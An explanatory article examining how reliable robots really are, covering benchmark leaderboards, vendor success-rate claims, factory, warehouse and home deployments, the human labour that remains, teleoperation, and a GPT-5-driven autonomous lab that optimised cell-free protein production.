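Results were far more encouraging on the November 2026 leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A system called AMP1 succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts (86.0%), while π0.5 succeeded in 336 of 1,200 (28.0%). The gap was wider on the most complex tasks, where AMP1 succeeded 79.1% of the time and π0.5 13.5%.

NVIDIA lists AMP1 as an "agentic" language model, not a VLA. The best conventional VLA on the leaderboard reached 49.2%. Language models did better here than when Anthropic had them supervise a VLA. In those tests, the combined system did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors came close and the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself. AMP1 also appears to receive depth images, which most of its rivals don't, but these can't explain much of its lead, because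 another agentic system with the same inputs scored only 28.2%.

NVIDIA supports its results by pointing out that policies rank in much the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. In RoboArena, volunteers run two policies on the same task and judge which did better, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. In the standard Elo formula, a policy that leads another by d points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that a tournament needs fewer real trials, which are expensive, and that developers find it harder to tune a model to a test when many people choose the tasks.

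However, an Elo rating measures only relative performance. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time can be rated far above one that succeeds 2% of the time. The agreement with RoboArena is therefore good evidence that RoboLab ranks policies correctly, but it doesn't mean AMP1 would complete 86% of tasks on a real robot.

Some volunteer teams that signed up to assess policies in RoboArena often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. If testers are more likely to abandon a comparison when the policy they favour is losing, the ratings will be biased towards that policy.

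### Where the high figures come from

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists its success rates. With five-fingered hands on a humanoid called Apollo 2, the model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed in a bulb only 36% of the time. It tied a bin bag in 44% of trials, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. With two-finger grippers on a pair of fixed arms, it succeeded 74.2% of the time at general pick-and-place and 89.6% of the time at precise insertion.

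The two bulb figures are the most informative because the robot, the hand and the object are the same in both. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* explains that unscrewing a bulb tolerates imprecision, whereas screwing one in requires the hand to keep it aligned while applying torque. The results don't support the article's conclusion that extra degrees of freedom made fine work worse, because the hands and the grippers did different tasks, and sealing a plastic bag may be harder than inserting a part. Google DeepMind makes a weaker claim in its own caption, that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging".

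In November the company announced version 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays, in the order that each car needed, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. They succeeded 96% of the time in what Google DeepMind calls a pilot. (UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* has the robots assembling components, but Infobae's description is of sorting.)

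Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) adds that the robot can correct deviations without human help. Neither Infobae article gives the number of trials or says how often a person stepped in, both of which affect what the 96% means. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true rate could be anywhere from about 80 to 99%, but with 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be 95 to 97%. It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole trays. If it refers to single brackets and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays would come out entirely right (0.96¹⁰), compared with 96% if it refers to whole trays.

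The company also says that version 2.5 improved success rates in the laboratory by 30 to 100%, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so a success rate of 36%, which version 2 had for screwing in the bulb, would rise to between 47 and 72%. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the team was still working towards human-level dexterity. Google DeepMind now claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the new version has achieved it, but gives no figures there, and the reported gains are too small to confirm the claim.

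Generalist AI claims that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on jobs ranging from folding boxes to fixing vacuum cleaners, but the company acknowledges that the figure doesn't apply to everything the model can do.

A test by DYNA Robotics, a company that makes folding robots, comes with better documentation. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. By the 3/n rule, the robot should need help no more than about once in 280 napkins. The success rate implies roughly five bad folds. (It also folded only one napkin every 100 seconds, which makes the claim of 60% of human speed look generous.)

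### Why 12.8% and 99% can both be true

The main reason is that DYNA's robot repeated one task with one kind of object, while π0.5 had to do 18 different tasks in RoboDojo. Robots also tend to have low success rates in broad tests of household work. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

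Success rates can vary widely even for a single skill. For plugging things in, they range from 0% to 100%. Ten openly available policies never plugged in RoboDojo's charger, while Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions with a gripper. Rivière and Denain cite a system that inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. They also cite a claim by the battery maker CATL of 99% success with connectors on flexible cables. Each result applies to particular parts, a particular robot and a particular amount of preparation, so the results don't conflict.

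Preparation often means tuning the robot to the place where it will work. According to Infobae, Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the maker of Apollo 2, said that the models improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the Mercedes line. RoboDojo's policies had about an hour of demonstrations per task. Weeks of tuning are worthwhile for a factory because it needs the same movement thousands of times. They aren't for someone who wants a robot to do an unfamiliar job once, who should expect a success rate closer to RoboDojo's. The rate could easily be lower, since RoboDojo's real robots worked under the lighting and cameras they had trained with.

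Tuning has limits even for a factory. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, according to UA.News. Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% means cutting failures from 40 in every 1,000 attempts to one.

Developers also choose what to count as success. RoboDojo would have reported 22.9% instead of 12.8% for π0.5 if it had published only the progress score. A warehouse might count a parcel that lands upside down in the right bin as a success, but a surgeon would need a needle to be correctly oriented.

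Finally, a test may allow retries. If a robot has a 78.5% chance of success on each attempt and can try three times, it will succeed about 99% of the time, because it fails only if all three attempts fail (0.215³ is about 1%). This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the robot doesn't repeat the same mistake, which is reasonable for picking up a box but wrong for pouring a drink. Time limits also matter because they restrict retries. RoboDojo's policies could try again only until their time ran out, whereas a robot that works overnight has more time to retry.

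### Generalists against specialists

The Toyota Research Institute tested whether it is best to train a separate model for each job, as the highest figures coming from narrow tests might suggest. Its paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, using 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

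The trials were blind and randomised. A person who knows which policy is running may place an object more helpfully or judge a doubtful result more kindly, even without meaning to. Randomising the order prevents one policy from getting all its trials before a camera slips or a gripper wears down.

Researchers need almost 400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. With ten trials of each, they would usually miss the difference, and the worse policy could easily score higher.

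According to Rivière and Denain, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialist models on nearly all tasks after some training on each one. The study also found that the model needed only a fraction of the data to learn complex new tasks, and that its performance rose predictably as the training data grew larger and more diverse.

This seems to contradict Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, who said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of abilities, according to UA.News. But the Toyota policies were trained broadly first and then narrowly. Broad training makes the tuning less work, but a developer still has to decide which tasks to tune for.

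### Six jobs, from cables to cooking

Overall averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Rivière and Denain's ratings are more useful because each task is strictly defined and the robot must usually handle objects it hasn't trained on. The ratings below date from February 2026.

| Job | Rating | Best evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots could plug in accessible connectors, but none had tried the cramped interior |
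| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned one type of plank |
| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | A robot opened a lockbox and a door about five times slower than a person, and another threaded shoelaces with 83% success |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first try |
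| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots cooked meat, shrimp and an omelette, but none had made pasta or a salad |

In the lock demonstration, Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. This affects the demonstration's rating because it suggests that the robot had learned those particular locks and would be of little use with others.

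Results since February don't clearly move any of the six jobs up a category. For cables and small objects, the 89.6% success rate for gripper insertion is encouraging, but the failures on RoboDojo's charger and pen tasks show that openly available models still lack the skill. Neither test involved the inside of a computer. RoboDojo's 18 real tasks include nothing like furniture assembly, and Apollo 2's trouble with a light bulb suggests that robots would also struggle with tasks that involve screws.

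Laundry has the strongest case for a higher rating. π0.7's results with T-shirts suggest laundry skills can now transfer between robots as well as between homes, but its 80% success rate is still too low for unattended work. For tidying, there is now a humanoid that can walk and crouch, and Parada writes that Gemini Robotics 2 enables it to clean up a cluttered room. She gives no success rate, and the results for bin bags and dustpans suggest the robot would leave some work unfinished.

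Robots have improved least at cooking. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can serve food with tongs, and π0.5 completed a RoboDojo task called "make food" once in ten tries. Neither comes close to meeting Rivière and Denain's standard, which requires a robot to chop the ingredients, cook a simple dish and then learn a similar recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. Mistakes are harder to undo in cooking than in folding or tidying, so allowing retries would help less.

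## Robots at work in factories, warehouses and homes

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long job. If a robot completes each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it finishes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% when p is 99% and about 95% when p is 99.9%.

Retries help a lot when mistakes do no damage. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can retry each step once, it fails a step for good only once in 10,000 tries and completes a 50-step job 99.5% of the time. If half of its mistakes are irreversible, such as breaking a glass, it completes the job only about 78% of the time. The robot also has to notice the mistake, which many of the policies in RoboDojo failed to do.

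A robot that makes too many mistakes to work alone can still be worth having if someone nearby can fix them and let it carry on. If it gets each step of a 50-step job right 99% of the time, it will need help once every two jobs on average. At 99.9%, it will need help once every twenty jobs.

### The human time that remains

A simple sum gives the human time left in each task:

L = S/N + qR + T/k + M

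S is the time people spend on setup, and N is the number of tasks that setup serves. A share q of the tasks fail, and a person spends time R fixing each failure. The robot spends time T on each task and one supervisor watches k robots, so each task takes T/k of the supervisor's time. M is the maintenance time per task. The robot saves labour only if L is less than the time a person would need to do the task by hand.

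ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel-hub bearings for cars at a factory in Hangzhou, uses 15 humanoid robots called Kuavo to load metal parts onto its production lines. The robot bends down, picks up a part, carries it to the line and bends again to put it down. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots loaded more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

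It isn't clear whether the 1,000 hours are a total for all 15 robots or the time each one ran. *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (2026), a report from the factory by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes them as a running total for all 15. That would be 67 hours each, or little more than eight shifts in about a year. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours and the 60,000 parts were divided among them, each would have handled only four parts an hour, far too few for a 40-second cycle. The figure could still be per robot if every part passed through all 15 workstations, so that each robot loaded all 60,000. In both plausible cases, a robot makes about 60 loadings per hour of running and, with a failure rate of 2%, fails about 1.2 times an hour.

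Neither account gives a repair time or the number of people who look after the robots, so the table below relies on assumptions. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts, and we assume that one person attended all of them, at 40 seconds each. We also assume that a failure takes two minutes to fix, that one supervisor watches all 15 robots, and that a robot needs an hour of maintenance for every 100 hours it runs.

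| Human time per loading | Over the first 60,000 loadings | Over 600,000 loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 10.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Fixing failures | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Supervision | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Maintenance | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 17.0 s | 8.0 s |

On these assumptions, the robots have so far used slightly more human time per loading than the 15 seconds a worker needs, but they would use only about half as much after ten times as many loadings. The comparison leaves out the training and supervision that workers also need. The setup figure is probably too low, because engineers also had to keep adjusting the grip force and the models. Kong Aixiang, ZhaoFeng's chairman, told 第一财经 that he had expected the robots to be ready for use once unpacked and charged, like a phone, but at first they fell over.

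The result also depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If each failed loading stops a ten-person line for two minutes, the workers lose 20 minutes between them. At a 98% success rate, that averages 24 seconds per loading, and the robots would never save any labour. If the robot simply picks the part up again, the workers lose almost no time at the same success rate.

The figures aren't independent. 黄 (2026), in *签约近3亿元机器人创新服务平台项目！兆丰股份子公司将提供巡检、软件升级等服务*, reports that ZhaoFeng owns 80% of a joint venture with Leju, which makes the Kuavo. In November the venture signed a contract worth nearly 300 million yuan (about $42 million) for a "robot innovation service platform". The buyer evidently expects the machines to need people to look after them, since the contract requires the venture to inspect the equipment, update the software, provide remote maintenance and train staff for a year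 after the buyer accepts the equipment. If the venture neglects this work and doesn't correct the failure within five days, it must pay 5,000 yuan a day.

A fixed robot arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, but it can't adapt by itself when the tools change. That is the argument for using humanoids at small and medium-sized manufacturers, which often switch products and in many cases still load parts by hand. At ZhaoFeng, engineers typically spend two to three hours of the working day making adjustments for each switch. Some of them have suggested having the robots make these adjustments outside working hours, which would remove skilled labour as well as lifting, but so far this is only an idea.

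At its current speed, a Kuavo would need about 20 hours to load as many parts as a worker does in eight. Kong wants to cut the cycle to 15 seconds within a year, and expects the investment to pay for itself in three to four years if the robots reach that speed. The robots would also have to last that long. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists maintenance costs, cycle times and energy use among the things humanoids have to get right to compete with traditional automation.

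### Warehouses and laundries

Robots do best in warehouses because the owner can arrange the building to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in a zone without people, and Rivière and Denain judge that it performs each operation at close to human speed. The arm can barely move around, so goods have to be brought to it. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its buildings, but most have little autonomy.

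Stretch, the Boston Dynamics robot that unloads containers, appears to work faster than people do in the clothing company Gap's warehouses. Rivière and Denain put its price at $300,000 to $500,000. An employee has to move it into place, but if each move takes ten minutes and the container holds a thousand boxes, that adds only 0.6 seconds of labour per box. A company that wants to cut its wage bill can ignore that time, but the warehouse still can't run without people.

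Humanoids are much less established in warehouses. The company Figure released an uncut video of one sorting parcels for an hour. The robot turned parcels so that a scanner could read the barcodes, and it handled soft packages more gently than boxes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and Rivière and Denain estimated that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. They knew of no real-world deployment, so they rated the task as validated in the lab.

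The logistics company GXO has one of the largest announced plans for humanoid robots in warehouses. It may deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The two companies have worked together since 2024, but the trials to test whether the robots are safe and productive enough don't begin until 2027. If the trials go well, the first deployment would follow in North America late that year.

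Commercial laundries are a better example of robots doing paid work. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks. That is about 2,200 towels a day, two and a half times the rate in the company's 24-hour napkin test, so either towels are quicker to fold or DYNA used several robots. At that pass rate, up to about 22 towels a day would have failed, and refolding them would take 11 minutes if each took half a minute.

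The nature of the task explains more of DYNA's success at folding towels than the 99% figure does. A bad fold is one of the least serious mistakes a robot can make, because nothing breaks, nobody has to stop the machine, and a person can deal with the whole pile at once. Towels are also nearly identical, so DYNA can use the same setup for a very large number of them.

### One workstation at a time

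Factories use newer robots mostly for single steps. According to Rivière and Denain, the battery maker CATL has humanoids that push connectors into battery packs, and it claims they work at human speed with a 99% success rate. If a pack had 20 connectors and the robot got each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of packs would have at least one bad connection. CATL would then need a reliable way to find the bad connections, and either a robot that can try again or a person to fix them.

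Arms on fixed stands can do similar work. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a system from Flexiv Robotics that uses vision and force sensing to plug memory cards into servers, and reports that a factory in Shanghai already uses it. A single workstation can take a lot of engineering. The article reports that a team from the robot maker JAKA needed a month to cut the time one of its arms took per box at a car headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28.

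Garment factories are testing robots on fabric, which is harder to handle. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing equipment, has robots that separate pieces of fabric, lay them flat and line them up for sewing. According to People's Daily, the company says its robots separate pieces successfully 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. Both figures are for one product category and one type of fabric. The company estimates that the robots could pay for themselves in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots perform individual processes well but can't run an entire production flow without people.

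PIABOT Robotics reports a better result from one trial at an electronics manufacturer, where its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one task every 12.6 seconds. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or about seven failures in a 20-hour day. Even that would be roughly 15 times better than the Kuavo. However, PIABOT's robot may have had an easier task, and both sets of figures come from companies that stand to gain from good results.

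Other humanoids are well behind. UBTech admits that its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Over a 20-hour day, that would amount to six to ten hours of human work. In demonstrations the Walker S2 can change its own battery, but it needs a different hand for each kind of task, and a person has to swap them. UBTech is developing a hand that can handle many kinds of component, and aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027.

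Announcements can make these robots sound more established than they are. In August 2025, AgiBot said that nearly 100 of its wheeled, two-armed robots would become "full-time employees" at a car-parts factory in Sichuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Fulin, which owns the factory, paid tens of millions of yuan for them. A purchase of this size shows that a manufacturer took the robots seriously, but the announcement was made before they started work and includes no success rate, output or staffing figures.

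According to City News Service's report on ZhaoFeng, humanoids aren't expected to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years. Scripted robot arms already do much of the welding and painting, so only some of these jobs still depend on people. The connector work at CATL suggests that eight years may be too long an estimate for the simpler parts of wiring, such as pushing in a plug at a workstation. Routing a loose bundle of cables through a car body is much harder.

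Robots also change the kind of labour a factory needs. Xiong Rong, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Xinhua that wider use of robots would create jobs in maintenance, debugging and further development. In the formula, S and M grow while the time spent on the task itself shrinks. Fewer people may do this work, but they have more specialised skills than people who load parts and are harder to replace at short notice.

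### How many robots are at work

Industrial robots are common, but manufacturers employ far more people than robots. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), the worldwide average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, and even there manufacturers employ about nine people per robot.

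China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to IFR. IFR expects companies worldwide to install 655,000 in 2026. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, which IFR counts separately. The largest group, 117,000, was for transport and logistics, where much of the work is moving things from place to place.

Humanoid robots are fewer, and their numbers are less certain. The market research firm IDC counts nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Its rival Counterpoint Research counts just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and Frost & Sullivan counts 36,000, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%*.

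Frost & Sullivan has the highest count but a lower revenue estimate than IDC, $540 million against $740 million. That is about $15,000 per robot, compared with nearly $30,000 for IDC. Frost & Sullivan may be including more of the small, cheap models, which would matter here because knee-high robots made for entertainment won't be used to load production lines.

In IDC's count, 69% of humanoids went to research and education, shows, and government centres that collect training data. That share was 83.8% in 2025, so the market is broadening. The remaining 7,700 or so robots went to factories, warehouses, shops, tourism and homes. Over the same six months, companies probably installed more than 300,000 industrial robots, based on the IFR's forecast for the year.

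The 7,700 figure counts shipments, so the number of robots doing useful paid work must be lower. Some of these robots are in trials. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, told the Financial Times that many deployments in China were still proof-of-concept demonstrations, according to Jacobs. The buyer in ZhaoFeng's contract runs a sports park. A robot can also be on a factory floor without working much, as the Kuavo's likely average of 67 hours in a year suggests. A single daily shift would have given each robot about 2,000 hours.

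Production targets are an even worse guide to how many robots are at work. UBTech aimed to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026, but IDC's figures in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* show that it shipped about 900 in the first half. AgiBot led with about 8,600, while Figure shipped tens. According to the same article, Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and 1X, which makes the household robot Neo, are still concentrating on development. Shanghai wants 8,000 humanoids on factory lines by 2028, which suggests that far fewer work there now.

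### Robots in the home

Most household robots that people buy clean floors or mow lawns, jobs that don't require hands. These two kinds form a market of about $10 billion a year, according to Rivière and Denain. Small humanoids have also started to reach homes in China, where companies sell them online for children's education and companionship. They count toward the shipment figures but do no housework.

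Robots with useful arms cost more. Neo costs $20,000, or $500 a month to rent. Rivière and Denain think a robot priced at around $20,000 could attract a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability. Current robots are far from that reliability on housework in general. Stanford found that they fail at about 88% of household tasks. The better demonstrations also leave awkward parts to people. For example, Figure's robot loads plates and glasses into a dishwasher, but not forks and knives.

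The labour formula helps explain why homes are harder than factories. Physical Intelligence collected just under nine hours of recordings for most of the household challenges that Holson set. If a family that did one load of laundry a week had to record nine hours to teach its robot to fold it, the setup would add about ten minutes of work per load in the first year. In a factory, nine hours of setup spread over 60,000 parts would add about half a second per part.

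If a robot trained in one home could work in others, its setup time would be spread over many more loads of laundry. If nine hours of recordings served 10,000 homes, the setup time per load would be close to zero. Physical Intelligence has moved in this direction with π0.6, which folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't seen. But each household has its own appliances and habits, so somebody still has to show the robot where things go.

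Fixing a robot's failures is also different at home because the owner usually has to do it. A robot that does ten jobs a day at 90% reliability fails once a day on average. Putting a dropped shirt back on the table takes seconds, but if the owner is at work, the robot may stand idle until the evening. A robot's slowness matters less if it can work while everyone is out, but to do that it must be able to recover on its own or get help from someone outside the home.

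### The remote operator

Help from somewhere else usually means teleoperation. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots needed remote control in many unusual situations, is a useful case because its robot takes out rubbish about ten times more slowly than a person. Suppose a person needs time H for a job, the robot takes s times as long, and an operator controls it for a share u of that time. The operator then spends

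u × s × H

on the job, which is less than H only if u is below 1/s. For a robot ten times slower than a person, the operator has to be in control less than 10% of the time. If the robot is five times slower, the limit is 20%. Above these limits, teleoperation uses more human time than doing the job by hand.

Companies may still have good reasons to use teleoperation. It can keep the operator away from a dangerous place, and it can save money without saving any labour if the operator lives in a country with lower wages. The recordings also help to train the next model. But a customer can easily credit the robot with work that a person did.

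One operator can also look after several robots if each rarely needs help. Suppose ten robots each need help 5% of the time, independently of one another. At any moment, there's a 60% chance that none of them needs help and about a 9% chance that two or more do, so that at least one has to wait. The wait is a nuisance if the robot is cleaning, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil needs someone immediately. The number of robots one operator can look after therefore depends on how often they need help and on the worst that can happen while one waits.

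Rivière and Denain say there is little public data on the robots' performance, and they don't report who Loki's operators are, how many robots each one handles or how often they take over. Without these details, we can't tell how much human work goes into a Loki robot's eight-hour shift. It could be anything from a few minutes to more than the job would take by hand.

How much of a job a remote operator controls also affects whether that person can act as a check on harmful plans. An operator who controls a robot throughout a job can see what it is doing and stop, but one who takes over for ten seconds may see only a gripper caught on a drawer and not know what the robot does for the rest of the day.

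## Laboratory automation and the work left to people

Laboratories suit robots better than homes do. Much of the work in a biology laboratory is moving small volumes of liquid between containers of standard sizes. A common one is the microplate, a plastic tray with 96 or 384 small wells, and a machine that can grip one can grip thousands of others. Even so, Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the US company Ginkgo Bioworks, estimates that people still do 99% of science by hand (Buntz, 2026, *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*). Her figure is a rough guess, and her company sells laboratory automation.

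### Five layers of automation

| Layer | What goes in | What the machines do | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handler | Plates, liquids and a program | Dispense measured volumes | Filled plates | Thick liquids, or solids forming in a solution |
| Workcell | Plates, supplies and a fixed workflow | Carry plates between connected instruments | Measurements | Any change of procedure |
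| Mobile robot | Samples and a map of the room | Carry samples between separate instruments | Samples in the right instrument | Moved equipment and tight fits |
| Cloud laboratory | A customer's instructions | Run them on shared instruments | Data sent to the customer | Requests the instruments can't handle, and queues |
| Closed-loop laboratory | A goal and a list of permitted ingredients | Choose each experiment from earlier results | Data and a better recipe | Wrong conclusions from bad measurements |

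Liquid handlers are machines that do the work of a pipette, the hand-held tool that draws up a set volume of liquid and releases it elsewhere. In most laboratories, a scientist puts a plate on the liquid handler, takes it off afterwards, and carries it to an incubator and then to a measuring instrument.

A workcell adds a robot arm that carries plates between instruments. Shetty compares it to a subway, which moves many people but only along a fixed route. Laboratories therefore buy workcells for procedures they expect to repeat many times. Ginkgo sells a more flexible version made of carts, each holding one instrument and a robot arm. A track carries plates between the carts, and scheduling software runs several experiments at once. index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that the company was about to join more than 100 carts into one setup in Boston, after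 installing about 50 pieces of equipment in three weeks.

These arms need little dexterity. Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), which reports on a visit to the Boston laboratory, describes one-armed machines in glass cases beside a track. Each arm handles objects of the same shape that arrive in the same place, so it is more like a welding robot in a car factory than a robot that tidies bedrooms.

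A mobile robot can use laboratory instruments that are not connected to one another. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool put a robot arm on a wheeled base and had it search for better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water with light. Their paper in Nature, *A mobile robotic chemist*, reports 688 experiments in eight days. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a review of the field, describes the free-roaming robot as a way to automate the researcher's tasks. A laboratory with such a robot can keep its existing instruments, but the robot has to position samples accurately at each one.

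Cloud laboratories let customers run experiments without being in the building. Ginkgo opened one to outside researchers in March 2026, with runs starting at $39, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Customers can describe an experiment in ordinary language, and software checks whether the laboratory's 70 or more instruments can run it and gives a price, according to Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure*. The laboratory's staff still handle the materials, so they are best placed to notice a harmful request.

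In a closed-loop laboratory, software also decides what to try next. Many use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result μ of each untried recipe and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. A simple version then picks the recipe with the highest value of

score = μ + κσ

where κ sets how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose the model predicts 50 ± 2 for one recipe and 45 ± 10 for another. With κ = 1 they score 52 and 55, so the laboratory tries the second, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better.

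### One plate, from request to result

OpenAI and Ginkgo used a closed loop to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. The method uses an extract of broken-up bacteria that contains the machinery for building proteins. Their test protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), glows green, so the brightness of a well indicates how much protein the mixture has made. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the work on each plate was divided in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

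| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Make the cell extract, DNA and stock solutions | People |
| Choose the mixtures | Machine (OpenAI's GPT-5 model) |
| Check that the laboratory can run the design | Machine, using rules that people wrote |
| Unpack supplies and load plates and liquids | People |
| Dispense ingredients and move the plate between instruments | Machine |
| Incubate the plate, then measure its brightness | Machine |
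| Convert brightness into an amount of protein | Machine |
| Spot a failed run | Both |
| Unload used plates and empty containers | People |
| Clean and repair the instruments | Presumably people |

Well before the robots start, staff grow bacteria, wash them, break them open and freeze the extract in portions. Others prepare the DNA that encodes the protein, and others make the stock solutions. One batch can supply many plates, so this work mostly counts as setup in the earlier labour formula.

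Each plate tests 78 mixtures in four wells each, using 312 of its 384 wells. The remaining wells hold known amounts of the protein and controls. The repeats are necessary because identical mixtures give different results. In early plates, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the repeats divided by their average) exceeded 40%. Staff tested the solutions by hand, found that some were forming solids or were not being dispensed accurately, and changed them. The typical coefficient then fell to 17%.

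That repair cut the uncertainty in an average of four wells, which is the coefficient of variation divided by √4, from about 20% to 8.5%. At 20%, a mixture that actually made a quarter more protein than another could easily have measured lower. GPT-5 had mentioned the variation in its notes, but people had to find the cause at the bench.

Machines detect some failures themselves. Before incubation, an instrument measures the plate to confirm that it contains the extract and the known amounts of protein. This check can't detect a mistake in the design. In one plate, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error that left every well with only two sugars in it. The robots carried out the design exactly, and the wells produced no protein.

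In another plate, the model specified so many ingredients that the calculated amount of water was negative. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume, but Smith and colleagues count it among the flaws they discovered after the run. They found such flaws in only two of 480 plates, but that count excludes designs that failed the automatic check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because not all of them passed.

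### What the 36,000 mixtures achieved

The project ran six rounds of experiments over six months in 2025. After each round, GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in those rounds, although their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The 36,000 mixtures cited in headlines include everything the team ran, on about 580 plates.

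The best mixture made sfGFP for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 in the best previous report, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. It also made 27% more protein per litre. People ran the reactions behind these results by hand, in 2 ml tubes. The robots used 384-well plates to narrow thousands of candidates down to a few. In those plates, the best mixture made about a tenth as much protein as in the tubes, probably because less oxygen reached it.

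The comparison has other weaknesses. The $698 figure is from Jewett's published results, so nobody tested the two recipes side by side. The two companies paid for the work, and their staff did it. The winning recipe also may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and Jewett's paper. People had also improved the DNA and the cell extract before that round, and Shetty credits both changes. Giving GPT-5 the better materials without the new tools, or the reverse, would have separated their effects, but the team was trying to lower the cost rather than measure GPT-5's contribution.

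The paper's list of author contributions is the best record of the human effort. Of the 52 authors, 27 made the DNA, extract, protein standards or solutions, or loaded and unloaded the machines. Eight of those 27 did the loading and unloading, along with the manual experiments. Six other authors monitored the laboratory remotely. The list doesn't mention cleaning or repair. Many of these people probably spent only a small part of the six months on the project, and we can't work out the labour per experiment without knowing their hours.

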